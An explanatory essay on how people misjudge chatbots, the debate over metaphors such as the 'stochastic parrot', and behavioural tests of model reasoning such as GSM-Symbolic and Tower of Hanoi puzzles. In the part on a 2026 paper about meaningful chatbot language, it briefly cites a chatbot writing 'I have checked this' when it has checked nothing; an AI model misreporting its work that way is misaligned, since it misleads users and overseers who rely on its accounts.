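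But the gap at 99% is only 0.013 and comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions. The scores in that column depend almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong, and they imply that people would have given both GPT-4 and the much weaker Alpaca a roughly 60% chance of answering those correctly. GPT-4's lead at 50% doesn't show that people understood it better either, because someone who said "60%" to every question would also score higher with a more accurate model. A simpler explanation that fits the numbers is that people had little idea which questions any of these models would get wrong.

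People probably mispredict language models partly because they judge a question's difficulty by how hard it is for people. Llama-2 answered a question about consumer spending correctly and then failed at plain arithmetic. It also kept track of who was playing which position in a soccer team, then failed on a problem with almost the same wording. Today's models probably wouldn't make these mistakes. In a small side experiment on chemistry and logic questions, Vafa and colleagues found that people's confident predictions were right more often about other people's answers than about a language model's. Some survey participants also reasoned from a folk theory of how the model works. One expected a straightforward answer because the model seemed to have "a database of regular and already answered questions".

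*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that using a chatbot for longer corrects such impressions. Each of 162 participants read a web page that described a language model accurately, oversold it or undersold it, and then did three tasks with the model. The description affected how people wrote their prompts, but the quality of the finished work depended only on the model's real ability. People's opinions of the model changed after they used it. This change was related to whether the model had met their expectations and how confident they had felt, but had no detectable relation to how well the work turned out. Three tasks are not much experience, and the researchers measured opinions, not predictions. Still, people can evidently work with a model and form an opinion that reflects its advertising more than its performance.

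### Telling a right answer from a wrong one

Someone who has seen a model's answer has more information than someone guessing in advance. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how much this helps. Their 301 participants read questions with a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions from the same kind of academic test that Vafa and colleagues used, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

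Steyvers and colleagues compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which users don't normally see. For multiple-choice questions, this confidence is the probability the model gives to the letter it chose, relative to the other letters. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true".

AUC here is the probability that a random correct answer gets a higher confidence rating than a random wrong one. The models' confidence had an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78. For participants who read the models' ordinary explanations, the AUC of their confidence ratings was between 0.59 and 0.60, not much better than the 0.5 expected by chance. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers to doubt, most of which participants did not get from the explanations.

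Participants also overestimated the accuracy of the multiple-choice answers. This may be partly because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so GPT-3.5 got only 55% of its set right and PaLM2 50%. A person used to a chatbot that is usually right would naturally overestimate its accuracy on such questions. This overestimation can't explain the low AUC, because raising every estimate by the same amount leaves the AUC unchanged.

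In a further experiment, each participant saw a mix of long explanations, short ones and single sentences such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors (the AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the single sentence, a difference that could easily be chance). Expressions of doubt lowered people's confidence. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's confidence, participants' estimates became more accurate and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This analysis reused existing answers and did not test a chatbot that writes this way.

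Even then, the participants' own answers didn't improve. Someone who rightly doubts an answer about high-school physics still needs to know some physics to correct it. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the model's answers on it.

Newer chatbots can state how sure they are of an answer, but those statements need some correction too. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that current models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), researchers asked models to estimate their chances on 1,140 programming tasks before attempting them. All the models overestimated their success, though most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. "90% sure" is therefore a reason to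 prefer that answer to one marked "60% sure", but not to expect such answers to be right nine times out of ten.

### When the reasoning is on display

Many chatbots now show a chain of thought, or a summary of one, before the answer. This text may seem to show how the model reached its answer, which Steyvers' participants could not see, but it may not reflect the real computation.

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that a system's written reasoning can mislead readers in two steps. Text that starts with "First, I identify the relevant variables" sounds like a person thinking, so readers come to believe that the system reasons. That alone doesn't make them defer to it, since many people can reason but aren't qualified to calculate a drug dose, for example. Readers defer when they also believe that the system is more expert than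 they are. In the extreme case, they let its judgement replace their own instead of weighing it with the other evidence.

Lack and colleagues make a conceptual argument, without participants or new data. They say that a chain of thought doesn't necessarily increase deference, and they call the evidence from general use largely anecdotal. Their better evidence comes from medicine and concerns other kinds of explanation. In one study, an AI system's explanations contradicted known medical facts, and some participants responded that "the model must know something I don't". In another, on skin conditions, lay people who read explanations written by a language model were more inclined to follow the AI's advice uncritically, while experienced physicians were better at resisting incorrect advice.

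*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested prediction more directly. Its 28 participants predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, first without and then with the model's explanations. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Practice may account for some of the added confidence, and an explanation isn't the same as a chain of thought. Even so, the result fits the pattern that worries Lack and colleagues, in which an account of a model's reasoning makes people feel that they understand the model but barely helps them predict it.

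Lack and colleagues also worry that people infer broad competence from success at a narrow task. The survey by Vafa and colleagues suggests that people are more selective, since seeing one answer usually didn't change what they expected on an unrelated question. Both could be right if people generalise further when they see a model's reasoning than when they see only its answer. Researchers could test this by adding chains of thought to the same survey.

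### Success is easier to predict than failure

People can predict an AI system's behaviour well when it does a familiar task much as they would. They can tell which of two very different posts GPT-4o will rate as better written, and could probably tell which of two emails a chatbot would call rude. They predict badly when the system follows a rule that is unfamiliar or combines unrelated factors, and when they have to say which question a model will get wrong or which fluent answer is false.

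As models improve, this weakness becomes harder to notice. Suppose a model answers 95 out of 100 questions correctly. A user who expects every answer to be right will predict correctly 95% of the time but foresee none of the failures. If the next model gets 98 right, the same user's predictions will be correct 98% of the time, although the user has learned nothing.

Telling people where a model fails may help them predict its behaviour more than showing them its reasoning does. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), researchers taught people some of a model's failure patterns, such as trouble with questions that involve calculation. This helped noticeably in some subjects. People also became more cautious about statistics, where they expected the model to succeed on 10 questions instead of 16. Their predictions for high-school computer science didn't change. The researchers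 suggest that people apply the lesson by matching a question's topic to the description they learned, which works only if failures cluster in topics that people recognise. The lesson also has to be about the model they are using, because a newer one may handle calculation well and fail elsewhere.

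## What do the rival descriptions of AI models claim?

People who have to judge a chatbot without seeing how it works often rely on a short description. Critics call it a parrot or autocomplete, while others call it a black box or an alien mind. Each phrase combines several claims, and a person can accept some and reject others.

### ELIZA and the program that lost its magic

People have argued over such descriptions since the first chatbots. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations, most famously in the role of a psychotherapist. He introduced it in *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966), an article he hoped would make the program seem less intelligent by explaining how it worked. Once someone explains a program's workings plainly enough, he wrote, "its magic crumbles away" and the observer thinks, "I could have written that."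 The observer then stops seeing the program as intelligent and treats it as a curiosity.

ELIZA scanned each sentence for keywords. Each keyword had templates for cutting the sentence into pieces and rules for reassembling some of them into a reply. For "It seems that you hate me", one template matched "you", then any number of words, then "me". A rule then put the words in between, whatever they meant, into a stock phrase, which gave "What makes you think I hate you".

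If ELIZA found no keyword, it printed an empty remark such as "Please go on" or reused something the user had typed earlier. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, the user says early on that a boyfriend made them come here. Much later the user types only "Bullies", and ELIZA prints a question about whether that has anything to do with the boyfriend. The program had no rule for "bullies", so it printed a sentence it had saved, which looked like insight. The role of therapist also made such replies seem natural, because a therapist who hears about a long boat ride can say "Tell me about boats" without anyone concluding that they know nothing about boats.

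Explaining ELIZA to people didn't stop them from becoming attached to it. Berry and Ciston (2024), in *Weizenbaum's Secretary*, quote Weizenbaum's recollection that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* reports that users still felt this intimacy after he told them that ELIZA didn't understand anything. Korducki, writing for History.com, quotes his 1976 conclusion that a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". This evidence is one man's memories of a few users rather than an experiment, but the "ELIZA effect" is now the usual name for crediting a conversational program with abilities it lacks.

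Weizenbaum's remark fits ELIZA better than it fits a trained network. *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* (2024) puts ELIZA at 200 lines of BASIC, a simple programming language, and argues that reading the code exposes the illusion. A reader can trace any of ELIZA's replies to the rule that produced it. The code of Karpathy's toy language model is just as short, and a reader may well think "I could have written that" about it, but couldn't think so about the weights, because nobody wrote them. Whatever produces a name the model invents is in those weights, so a reader can't trace the name in the same way.

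The evidence against ELIZA's intelligence was that its templates ignored what words meant, not that someone could explain how it worked. If being explainable ruled out intelligence, a complete explanation of the brain would show that people lack it too. In the same article, Weizenbaum suggested that a better test is whether a program can draw valid conclusions from what people tell it, not just keep a conversation going. ELIZA discarded almost everything the user typed, so it had little to draw conclusions from.

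*ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) claims that LLMs are "essentially as lost as ELIZA" when a conversation takes a new direction or refers back to something earlier. This claim is testable, and it describes today's chatbots poorly, because they can usually answer questions about what a user typed earlier.

### A parrot, a blurry JPEG and autocomplete

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked how big language models should be allowed to get, starting with their environmental impact. They cited an estimate that training a single model, including an automated search for its design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for the average person. They asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives or Sudan to suffer the effects of climate change when nobody was building such models in Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

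Bender and colleagues argued that text from the web overrepresents younger people and those in developed countries, and that models trained on it absorb its prejudices. They recommended that developers collect only as much text as they can document. They also worried that researchers were pursuing high scores on tests of language understanding with systems that passed them without understanding language.

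The parrot comes in only after all this, in an explanation of why people read too much into a model's text. Readers build a picture of the writer's beliefs and intentions, and they do so even when there is no writer. Bender and colleagues argued that a model learns only the form of language, because its training data contain neither the things that words refer to nor a listener to share thoughts with. It is therefore "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probabilities, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". (*Stochastic* means involving chance.)

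They warned that such text could spread stereotypes, fill extremist message boards with imaginary supporters, or lead readers to trust fluently written mistakes. In one case they cite, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after machine translation turned his "good morning" into "attack them".

Most of the paper's argument doesn't depend on the claim that models are parrots. Training emits the same amount of carbon whether or not the model understands anything, and a model that did understand could still pick up prejudices from its data. A reader can therefore reject the parrot claim and still accept these warnings.

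The premise about training is also out of date. Bender and colleagues defined a language model as a system trained to predict text, which leaves out reinforcement learning, where a model is trained on scores for its responses. One could reply that a score is still not a shared thought, but "trained only on form" no longer fully describes commercial models.

*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) accepts the paper's concern about readers but rejects its claim about meaning. It argues that the plain meaning of what ChatGPT writes encourages users to misunderstand how ChatGPT works and what it can do. For example, if a chatbot writes "I have checked this" when it hasn't checked anything, the sentence misleads people because its words have meaning.

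In 2023 the writer Ted Chiang called ChatGPT a "blurry JPEG" of the web. JPEG is an image format that saves space by discarding detail, and Lin describes the phrase as an analogy about compression. The analogy helps explain why a model can get the outline of a famous event right but invent the details of an obscure one. It also fits the flagship K2 model, which learned from about 40 tokens of text for each of its weights, far too much to store word for word.

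But a model can write about a combination of things that no web page has mentioned, while a JPEG can only show the picture that someone compressed. Compression also doesn't rule out learning general procedures, since the most compact way to store a very large multiplication table is to store the rule for multiplying. The analogy therefore doesn't settle the main disagreement between critics and defenders of the models, which is how much of what a model stores is blurred examples and how much is rules.

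"Autocomplete" compares a chatbot to the feature that suggests the next word on a phone. The comparison describes the output correctly, but it doesn't show that the process inside is as simple as a phone's, as people often assume. Training rewards good predictions however the network makes them, so knowing what a network was trained to do tells us little about how it works. A network could complete "17 × 24 =" by having seen the answer or by multiplying. Evolution is a loose parallel. It selected our ancestors for how well they reproduced, and the result was people who do mathematics and use contraception.

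### Grown, alien, opaque

Other descriptions stress how strange the models are, or how little anyone knows about them. One is that models are "grown, not built", an idea that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, repeated in a 2025 essay. It means that developers set up the training but don't design the mechanism it produces. This is true of the weights but not of the rest of the product, and even the weights depend on the developers' choices.

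Calling a model an "alien mind" implies both that it has a mind and that this mind is unlike a human one. The comparison with people is easier to test. Earlier models made mistakes that people found hard to predict from the questions the models answered correctly, which is some evidence that their abilities don't go together the way a person's do. But this difference is not evidence that a model has a mind, since a pocket calculator is also very unlike a person.

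A "black box" is a device whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose insides they can't. The term fits a closed AI product for its users, but not for its developer, who can read the model's weights but struggles to explain them. It is therefore false that nobody can look inside a model. The claim that nobody can fully explain what they find there could become false as research advances.

In 2020, Alexander Campolo and Kate Crawford coined the term "enchanted determinism" for descriptions of AI as both remarkably accurate and beyond explanation. They argued that this air of magic shields the people who make the systems from responsibility. This argument could hold even if the systems really are opaque, because a company can truthfully say that it doesn't know why its model wrote something and still be responsible for releasing the model.

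At least one tribunal has rejected an attempt to shift the blame in this way. Lin describes *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which the airline's chatbot gave a customer false information. The tribunal held the airline liable and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could be separately responsible. It did not need to know how the chatbot had arrived at its answer.

### Separating the parrot claims

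In *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, David Manheim, who researches AI risk, identifies seven claims that people make with the phrase "stochastic parrot". He argues that people who disagree about nearly everything else can all endorse the phrase, and that a critic whose claim fails can switch to another without admitting it. The table gives his verdict on each claim and the kind of evidence that would count against it.

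| Claim about language models | What would count against it | Manheim's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| They only reproduce statistics about which words follow which | Good answers to texts unlike any in the training data | Dead |
| Their skill is brittle | Steady performance on unfamiliar problems | Ill or dead |
| They lack the internal process that reasoning requires | Finding that process inside them | Ill or dead |
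| They can't revise their beliefs | Correcting an answer in the light of new information | Dead |
| They have no goals | Pursuing an aim across situations without instructions | Ill |
| They can't be responsible for what they say | A change in law or custom | Impossible to refute by engineering |
| They lack a soul, consciousness or another ingredient that no computation supplies | Nothing | Impossible to refute |

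Manheim criticizes the phrase, and others would dispute several of these verdicts, especially the one on brittleness, which depends on test results. But the list makes it easier to check what a particular critic means. Four versions are common in public debate: that a model is a look-up table, that it only knows word statistics, that its words don't refer to the world, and that it doesn't understand.

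The look-up table is the description closest to what the public believes, since the database was the most popular answer in the Searchlight poll. It is also the easiest to rule out. A complete table would need an entry for every text the model might receive. The K2 model's vocabulary of 250,624 tokens allows about $10^{54}$ texts of just ten tokens, but its training data contain only about $1.5 \times 10^{13}$ tokens. Most long prompts are therefore new, and a table built from the training data would have no entry for them. Models do sometimes copy passages word for word, particularly famous ones.

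A model of word statistics can handle some new sentences, because it needs to have seen only short pieces of them. Older language models, called n-gram models, worked like this. They estimated the probability of a word $w$ after a short phrase $h$ by counting:

$$P(w \mid h) = \frac{\text{number of times } w \text{ follows } h}{\text{number of times } h \text{ occurs}}$$

If "sat on the" occurs 200 times in the training text and "mat" follows it 30 times, the estimated probability of "mat" is 0.15. If the phrase never occurs, the formula gives 0 divided by 0, and the program has to use a shorter phrase instead. Such models usually worked with five words or fewer, so their predictions did not reflect anything earlier in the paragraph.

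Manheim's essay denies that LLMs are Markov chains, systems whose next step depends only on their current state. Strictly speaking, an LLM with fixed weights and a limited context is a Markov chain if its state is all the text in its context. But Manheim is right that an LLM doesn't compute its probabilities from a table of phrase counts. He is less fair in saying that the 2021 definition of a parrot describes the older models, because Bender and colleagues explicitly contrasted n-gram models with newer networks that take in much longer passages.

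The claim that a model's words don't refer to the world is harder to settle. Bender had already argued for it with Alexander Koller in 2020, using the example of an octopus that taps a cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages. When a bear attacks one islander and she asks for help, the octopus has nothing useful to say, because it has never seen a bear or a stick. As Manheim notes, the example suggests that a system that lacks meaning will fail at prediction. On this reading, a model's good advice about unfamiliar physical situations is evidence against the claim. Someone could instead hold that words learned without experience of the world never refer to anything, however good the advice is, but no test of a model's answers could disprove that view.

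"It doesn't understand" is the vaguest of the four, because people disagree about what understanding is. In a 2022 survey, before ChatGPT came out, language researchers split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some meaningful sense. The result is dated, since both the models and their training have changed. But it shows that people who built these systems for a living could agree on how they worked and still give opposite answers, so the disagreement wasn't just between experts and a less informed public.

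A critic can make the claim testable by saying what understanding requires. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist whom Manheim discusses, grants that LLMs have rich internal representations. But he thinks they lack explicit variables and rules, and will therefore fail on problems that differ too much from their training. As Manheim says, recent progress is some evidence against this view but doesn't settle the question.

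Bender and colleagues suggest that one way to recognise a real intention to communicate is to ask whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of what it writes. By that standard, the Air Canada ruling is relevant to whether the chatbot had such an intention, even though the ruling didn't change the chatbot. Manheim similarly concludes that whether to hold a model responsible is partly a decision for society.

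The parrot description still has good defenders. *In defense of stochastic parrots*, an essay from February 2026, argues that "stochastic" is an almost perfect word for how models produce text, and that no conscious being produces the words. The essay accepts that the models are useful to millions of people and that training methods introduced since 2021 have made them much more capable. It even argues that their usefulness is the problem in schools, because students use them to avoid the effort that learning requires.

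This is a reasonable position. A model produces true and false sentences by the same process, and people who remember this may be less inclined to trust a reply just because it is fluent. The essay is weaker on what happens before the model picks a word. It describes training as keeping a "statistical word ledger" or "a little database". A trained network contains no such ledger, and the image leads readers back to the mistaken idea that the model looks things up. The word "parrot" also doesn't explain where the probabilities come from.

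Bender and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, now describe AI systems differently. According to Manheim, Bender's 2025 book with Alex Hanna calls the models "souped-up autocomplete". Mitchell, who signed the 2021 paper as Shmargaret Shmitchell, co-wrote a 2025 paper that warns against autonomous agents and describes them as having abilities well beyond parroting.

### Six misconceptions and a publisher's policy

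Lin also criticises people who use phrases such as "proto-agents" and "superhuman reasoners" to exaggerate what models are. Lin says many slogans began as limited comparisons and became folk theories when people used them to describe the whole system. Each of the six misconceptions Lin describes starts from something true, and two of them come in opposite versions.

| Misconception | What it gets right | Error that follows |
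|---|---|---|
| A model is just autocomplete or a parrot | Its first training is next-token prediction | Ignoring what it can do with tools and further training |
| It gives the average of the internet | It learns the patterns of its training text | Thinking that bland writing is inevitable |
| It only memorises | It repeats some passages word for word | Treating everything it writes as copied |
| It remembers everything about me, or nothing | Its weights stay fixed in use, but products can save notes | Misjudging where personal data are |
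| Fine-tuning is a removable filter | Products often do have separate filters | Expecting a neutral model underneath |
| It thinks like a person, or understands nothing | It can do many tasks without a human-like mind | Crediting it with beliefs, or dismissing its real abilities |

A model that gives one word a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4 will write one or the other, not something halfway between them. Describing its output as the "average of the internet" therefore confuses a set of probabilities with a single draw. Lin blames bland writing on product settings and on training that favours safe phrasing. Systems can go well beyond typical human output if something checks their attempts. AlphaEvolve, which combines an LLM with an automatic search, matched the best known solutions to most of 67 mathematical problems and improved on several. But Lin cites a study in which stories written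 with an LLM's help were individually more creative and more like one another. Someone who uses a chatbot with its usual settings may therefore get much the same ideas as everyone else, even though the model could produce others.

The belief about fine-tuning is also wrong, although fine-tuning can be partly reversed. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, refuses some political questions, but independent groups have retrained it to answer them. Others report removing the weights most closely linked to the censorship while largely preserving the model's performance on standard tests. Removing fine-tuning still doesn't reveal a neutral model, because the original training text had its own biases and omissions.

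Lin applies the list to scientific publishers' AI policies as they stood on 1 April 2026. SAGE, a large academic publisher, warns authors that some LLMs may have learned only from data up to a certain year, so their knowledge may be incorrect or incomplete. Lin objects that this overlooks products that search for current information, and would instead ask whether the system used does this and how the author checked its claims.

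SAGE also warns that an LLM could reproduce large chunks of existing text without citing it. Lin agrees that this is a risk but thinks the wording encourages the look-up table view and distracts from a more common problem, which is that models paraphrase someone's argument or borrow its structure without credit. Software that searches for matching text could easily miss this.

Finally, SAGE states that these systems are "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". Lin groups this claim with the belief that models understand nothing, because it treats creative and critical thinking as something a system either has completely or lacks. Lin would ask which task the author gave the model and how reliably the model does it.

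Some of this criticism is a little harsh. SAGE's warnings about old data and copied text are hedged and true as far as they go. A warning about old data also isn't really a claim that models write the average of the internet. Lin agrees with the policies' main demands, that authors disclose their use of AI, check their citations and protect confidential material. The statement about creative thinking is the clearest mistake, since it uses a disputed view of the mind to justify a rule.

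Better wording might not change much by itself. In one analysis Lin cites, about 70% of journals had adopted AI policies, but authors rarely disclosed their use of AI. The analysis found no detectable difference between journals with and without policies in how much AI-assisted writing they published. Still, a publisher can require authors to check every reference against the original source without taking a position on whether a model can think.

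## Do behavioural tests show that models only match patterns?

Behavioural tests rule out the claim that a chatbot is a look-up table, and they make it hard to defend the claim that it only knows which words tend to follow which. Both claims are about the chatbot's mechanism, but they also predict its behaviour, so people can test them without looking inside. The tests haven't settled a more careful claim, that models succeed only on problems close to those in their training data.

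Researchers who study animals face the same difficulty. In *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Gilestro describes an experiment in which bumblebees watched another bee roll a ball to a target for sugar, and learned to do it themselves. They rolled the nearest ball, although the other bee had moved one farther away. A bee that merely copied what it saw would have chosen the farther ball.

Researchers also test language models in situations where two explanations predict different behaviour. They write new questions, alter old ones, make a puzzle longer or compare the model with a simple program that counts words. The results can mislead, because a model can answer correctly after seeing the question in training, or fail for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested, much as a good driver can fail a driving test through nerves. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière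 and Buckner (2026) draw on cognitive science's distinction between performance and competence, and treat performance on a task as only provisional evidence of competence.

### What counting rules out

A look-up table built from the training text would lack an entry for most long prompts, as the figures for the K2 model showed. Even a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, about the size of GPT-2's, allows $50{,}000^{10}$, or about $10^{47}$, sequences of ten tokens. A training text of 15 trillion tokens contains at most 15 trillion of them.

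This comparison somewhat overstates the problem for a look-up table, because almost all of those sequences are gibberish that nobody would type. If only 20 tokens made sense at each position, there would be $20^{10}$, or about $10^{13}$, sensible sequences of ten tokens, roughly as many as the training text could hold. But people also type longer prompts. For a question of 50 tokens, the same assumption gives about $10^{65}$ possibilities, far more than the training text could hold.

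Models are also too small to store all their training text, but they can memorise particular passages, which may include the questions in a well-known test.

Producing new text is not enough to show that a model has learned more than which words go together. An n-gram model, which uses only word statistics, can write "the nurse opened the window" after reading "the nurse opened the door" and "he opened the window".

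Grammar provides a better test. After "The keys to the cabinet", the next word should be "are", but a program that uses only the last two words, "the cabinet", will tend to predict "is". According to Millière and Buckner, many experiments of this kind suggest that modern language models follow the structure of the sentence. A model might still succeed because it has read thousands of sentences of the same shape. To rule this out, researchers trained models only on text in which the subject was right next to its verb. The models still made the two agree in new sentences that put many words between them, where a program that had learned to match each verb to the word before it would have failed.

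This is strong evidence because the researchers knew exactly what the models were trained on. But it only concerns grammar, and sceptics are usually more interested in reasoning. Millière and Buckner describe a more careful sceptic, who grants that models handle new cases but says they do so by interpolating, which works when the training data contain plenty of similar examples. On this view, models can't reliably extrapolate to cases with little or nothing like them in the data. Most of the well-known tests of reasoning are designed to check this.

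### Changing a school maths problem

By 2024, the best models could solve about 95% of GSM8K, a popular set of more than 8,000 school maths questions. The questions were public, so models might have seen the answers in training. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of the questions into templates and filled each one with 50 different sets of names and numbers.

They also made some of the problems longer by adding clauses. In one, a 60-minute phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, for a total of $31. An added clause lowers the rate to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which brings the total to $24. A second takes 25% off any bill over $10, which brings it to $18.

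Finally, they added remarks that didn't affect the correct answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, though five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the 25 models.

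| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two more clauses | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models probably don't reason logically but try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data. Their weakest evidence for this comes from changing the names and numbers in the questions. GPT-4o's score barely changed, and o1-mini's went up. o1-preview's score fell by 3.3 points, but this could be chance, because a score of 96% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 2 points. Critics made a similar objection, and in a revised version Mirzadeh and colleagues grant that the falls aren't significant under the critics'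 assumptions. Some smaller models did noticeably worse on the new versions, which suggests that their training data may have included the original questions.

The extra clauses cut the small models' scores by more than half but hardly affected o1-preview's. Longer problems are harder for people too, so this difference is better evidence of how capable the models were than of whether they reasoned.

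The effect of irrelevant remarks is harder to explain away, because every model's score fell by between 18 and 67 points. Even o1-preview made clear mistakes. One question asked what Liam should pay now for some school supplies, and mentioned that prices were 10% lower last year. The model took 10% off today's prices and answered $261.90 instead of $291. Several of the models did no better when they were first shown eight solved versions of the same problem without the remark.

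School maths problems rarely contain unnecessary numbers. A solver who has practised on thousands of them may learn to use every number, which is pattern-matching in a fairly plain sense. People can pick up this habit too. Mirzadeh and colleagues say they wouldn't expect new names to throw a student with real understanding, but they assume this rather than measure it. If a class of twelve-year-olds also subtracted the small kiwis, the mistake would be poor evidence of a difference between models and people.

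### Puzzles that get longer

Another way to test whether a model has learned a procedure or only memorised examples is to make a puzzle bigger while keeping its rules the same. Someone who knows the procedure can keep applying it after memorised solutions run out.

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tried this on four puzzles. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player has to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, with a third peg to help. Players may move only one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move $n$ disks, a player first moves the top $n-1$ out of the way, then moves the largest disk, then puts the others back on top of it. If $M_n$ is the number of moves, this gives

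$$M_n = 2M_{n-1} + 1, \quad M_1 = 1, \quad \text{so} \quad M_n = 2^n - 1$$

Three disks need 7 moves and ten need 1,023.

Shojaee and colleagues tested models that write a chain of thought, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on puzzles of increasing size. The models did well on small puzzles but failed almost completely beyond a certain size. Claude solved the Tower of Hanoi almost every time with five disks, but began to fail at around eight. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed almost completely, the models wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of room to write more. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt made little difference.

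Newspapers reported the result as a collapse of AI reasoning. Within days, Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, crediting most of the writing to Claude Opus, a language model. The reply's most damaging objection concerned River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. If the boat holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues had included such cases and counted them as failures by the models.

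Lawsen also argued that the longer Hanoi solutions exceeded the models' output limit. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for the 12-disk solution but not the 13-disk one. Some models wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. When Lawsen asked instead for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, the models nearly always got it right, though Lawsen admits running too few trials for a firm conclusion.

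Shojaee and colleagues then dropped the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, and most of the collapse remained. Models were already failing River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 crossings, and a Hanoi solution for eight disks needs only about 2,550 tokens by Lawsen's own estimate. The program is also weak evidence, because the procedure for the Tower of Hanoi is in many textbooks and a model could have memorised it.

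If a solver knows the procedure but sometimes makes a mistake, its accuracy would also collapse on larger puzzles. If each move is right with probability $p$, the chance of getting all $m$ moves right is $p^m$, which falls quickly as the number of moves grows.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the answer | Chance of no slip at 99% per move | at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
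| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Practically 0% | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Practically 0% | Practically 0% |

Shojaee and colleagues point out that with ten disks the first mistake typically came after about 100 moves, long before any output limit. A solver that gets 1% of moves wrong would also make its first mistake after about 100 moves, on average. But Claude sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks, so the match isn't perfect, and larger puzzles seem to cause more mistakes per move. Random token selection isn't the main cause of the mistakes, because DeepSeek-R1's accuracy still collapsed when the software always picked the most likely token.

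The models don't carry out the procedure as reliably as an ordinary program would, but this doesn't show that they had only memorised solutions. A person who understood the procedure perfectly might also lose track during 1,023 moves, especially without pegs to look at.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both of Lawsen's objections with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To remove the length problem, they asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the model had reached. The model still struggled from about eight disks upwards. This counts against the idea that models fail only because the answer is too long, although the model also had to work out from the position how far it had got. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from four disks upwards. They often made only legal moves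 but went back and forth without finishing.

Results on River Crossing were very different when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles. Gemini reliably solved a version with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four. This takes 197 crossings but only one routine: two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and they repeat this until everyone is over. The hardest versions had only four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, and few sequences of crossings solve them.

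Shojaee and colleagues also thought it significant that a model could make 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only four in River Crossing. They suggested this was because larger River Crossing puzzles are rarer on the web. That may be part of the reason, but the Tower of Hanoi also has a routine that gives every next move, while River Crossing with a small boat requires a search. A person who had never seen either puzzle might also find River Crossing harder.

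### Scores by October 2026

Developers have since replaced all of these models, and scores on newer tests have risen quickly. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule and apply it to another grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers should help little. Scores rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 92.5% in July 2026.

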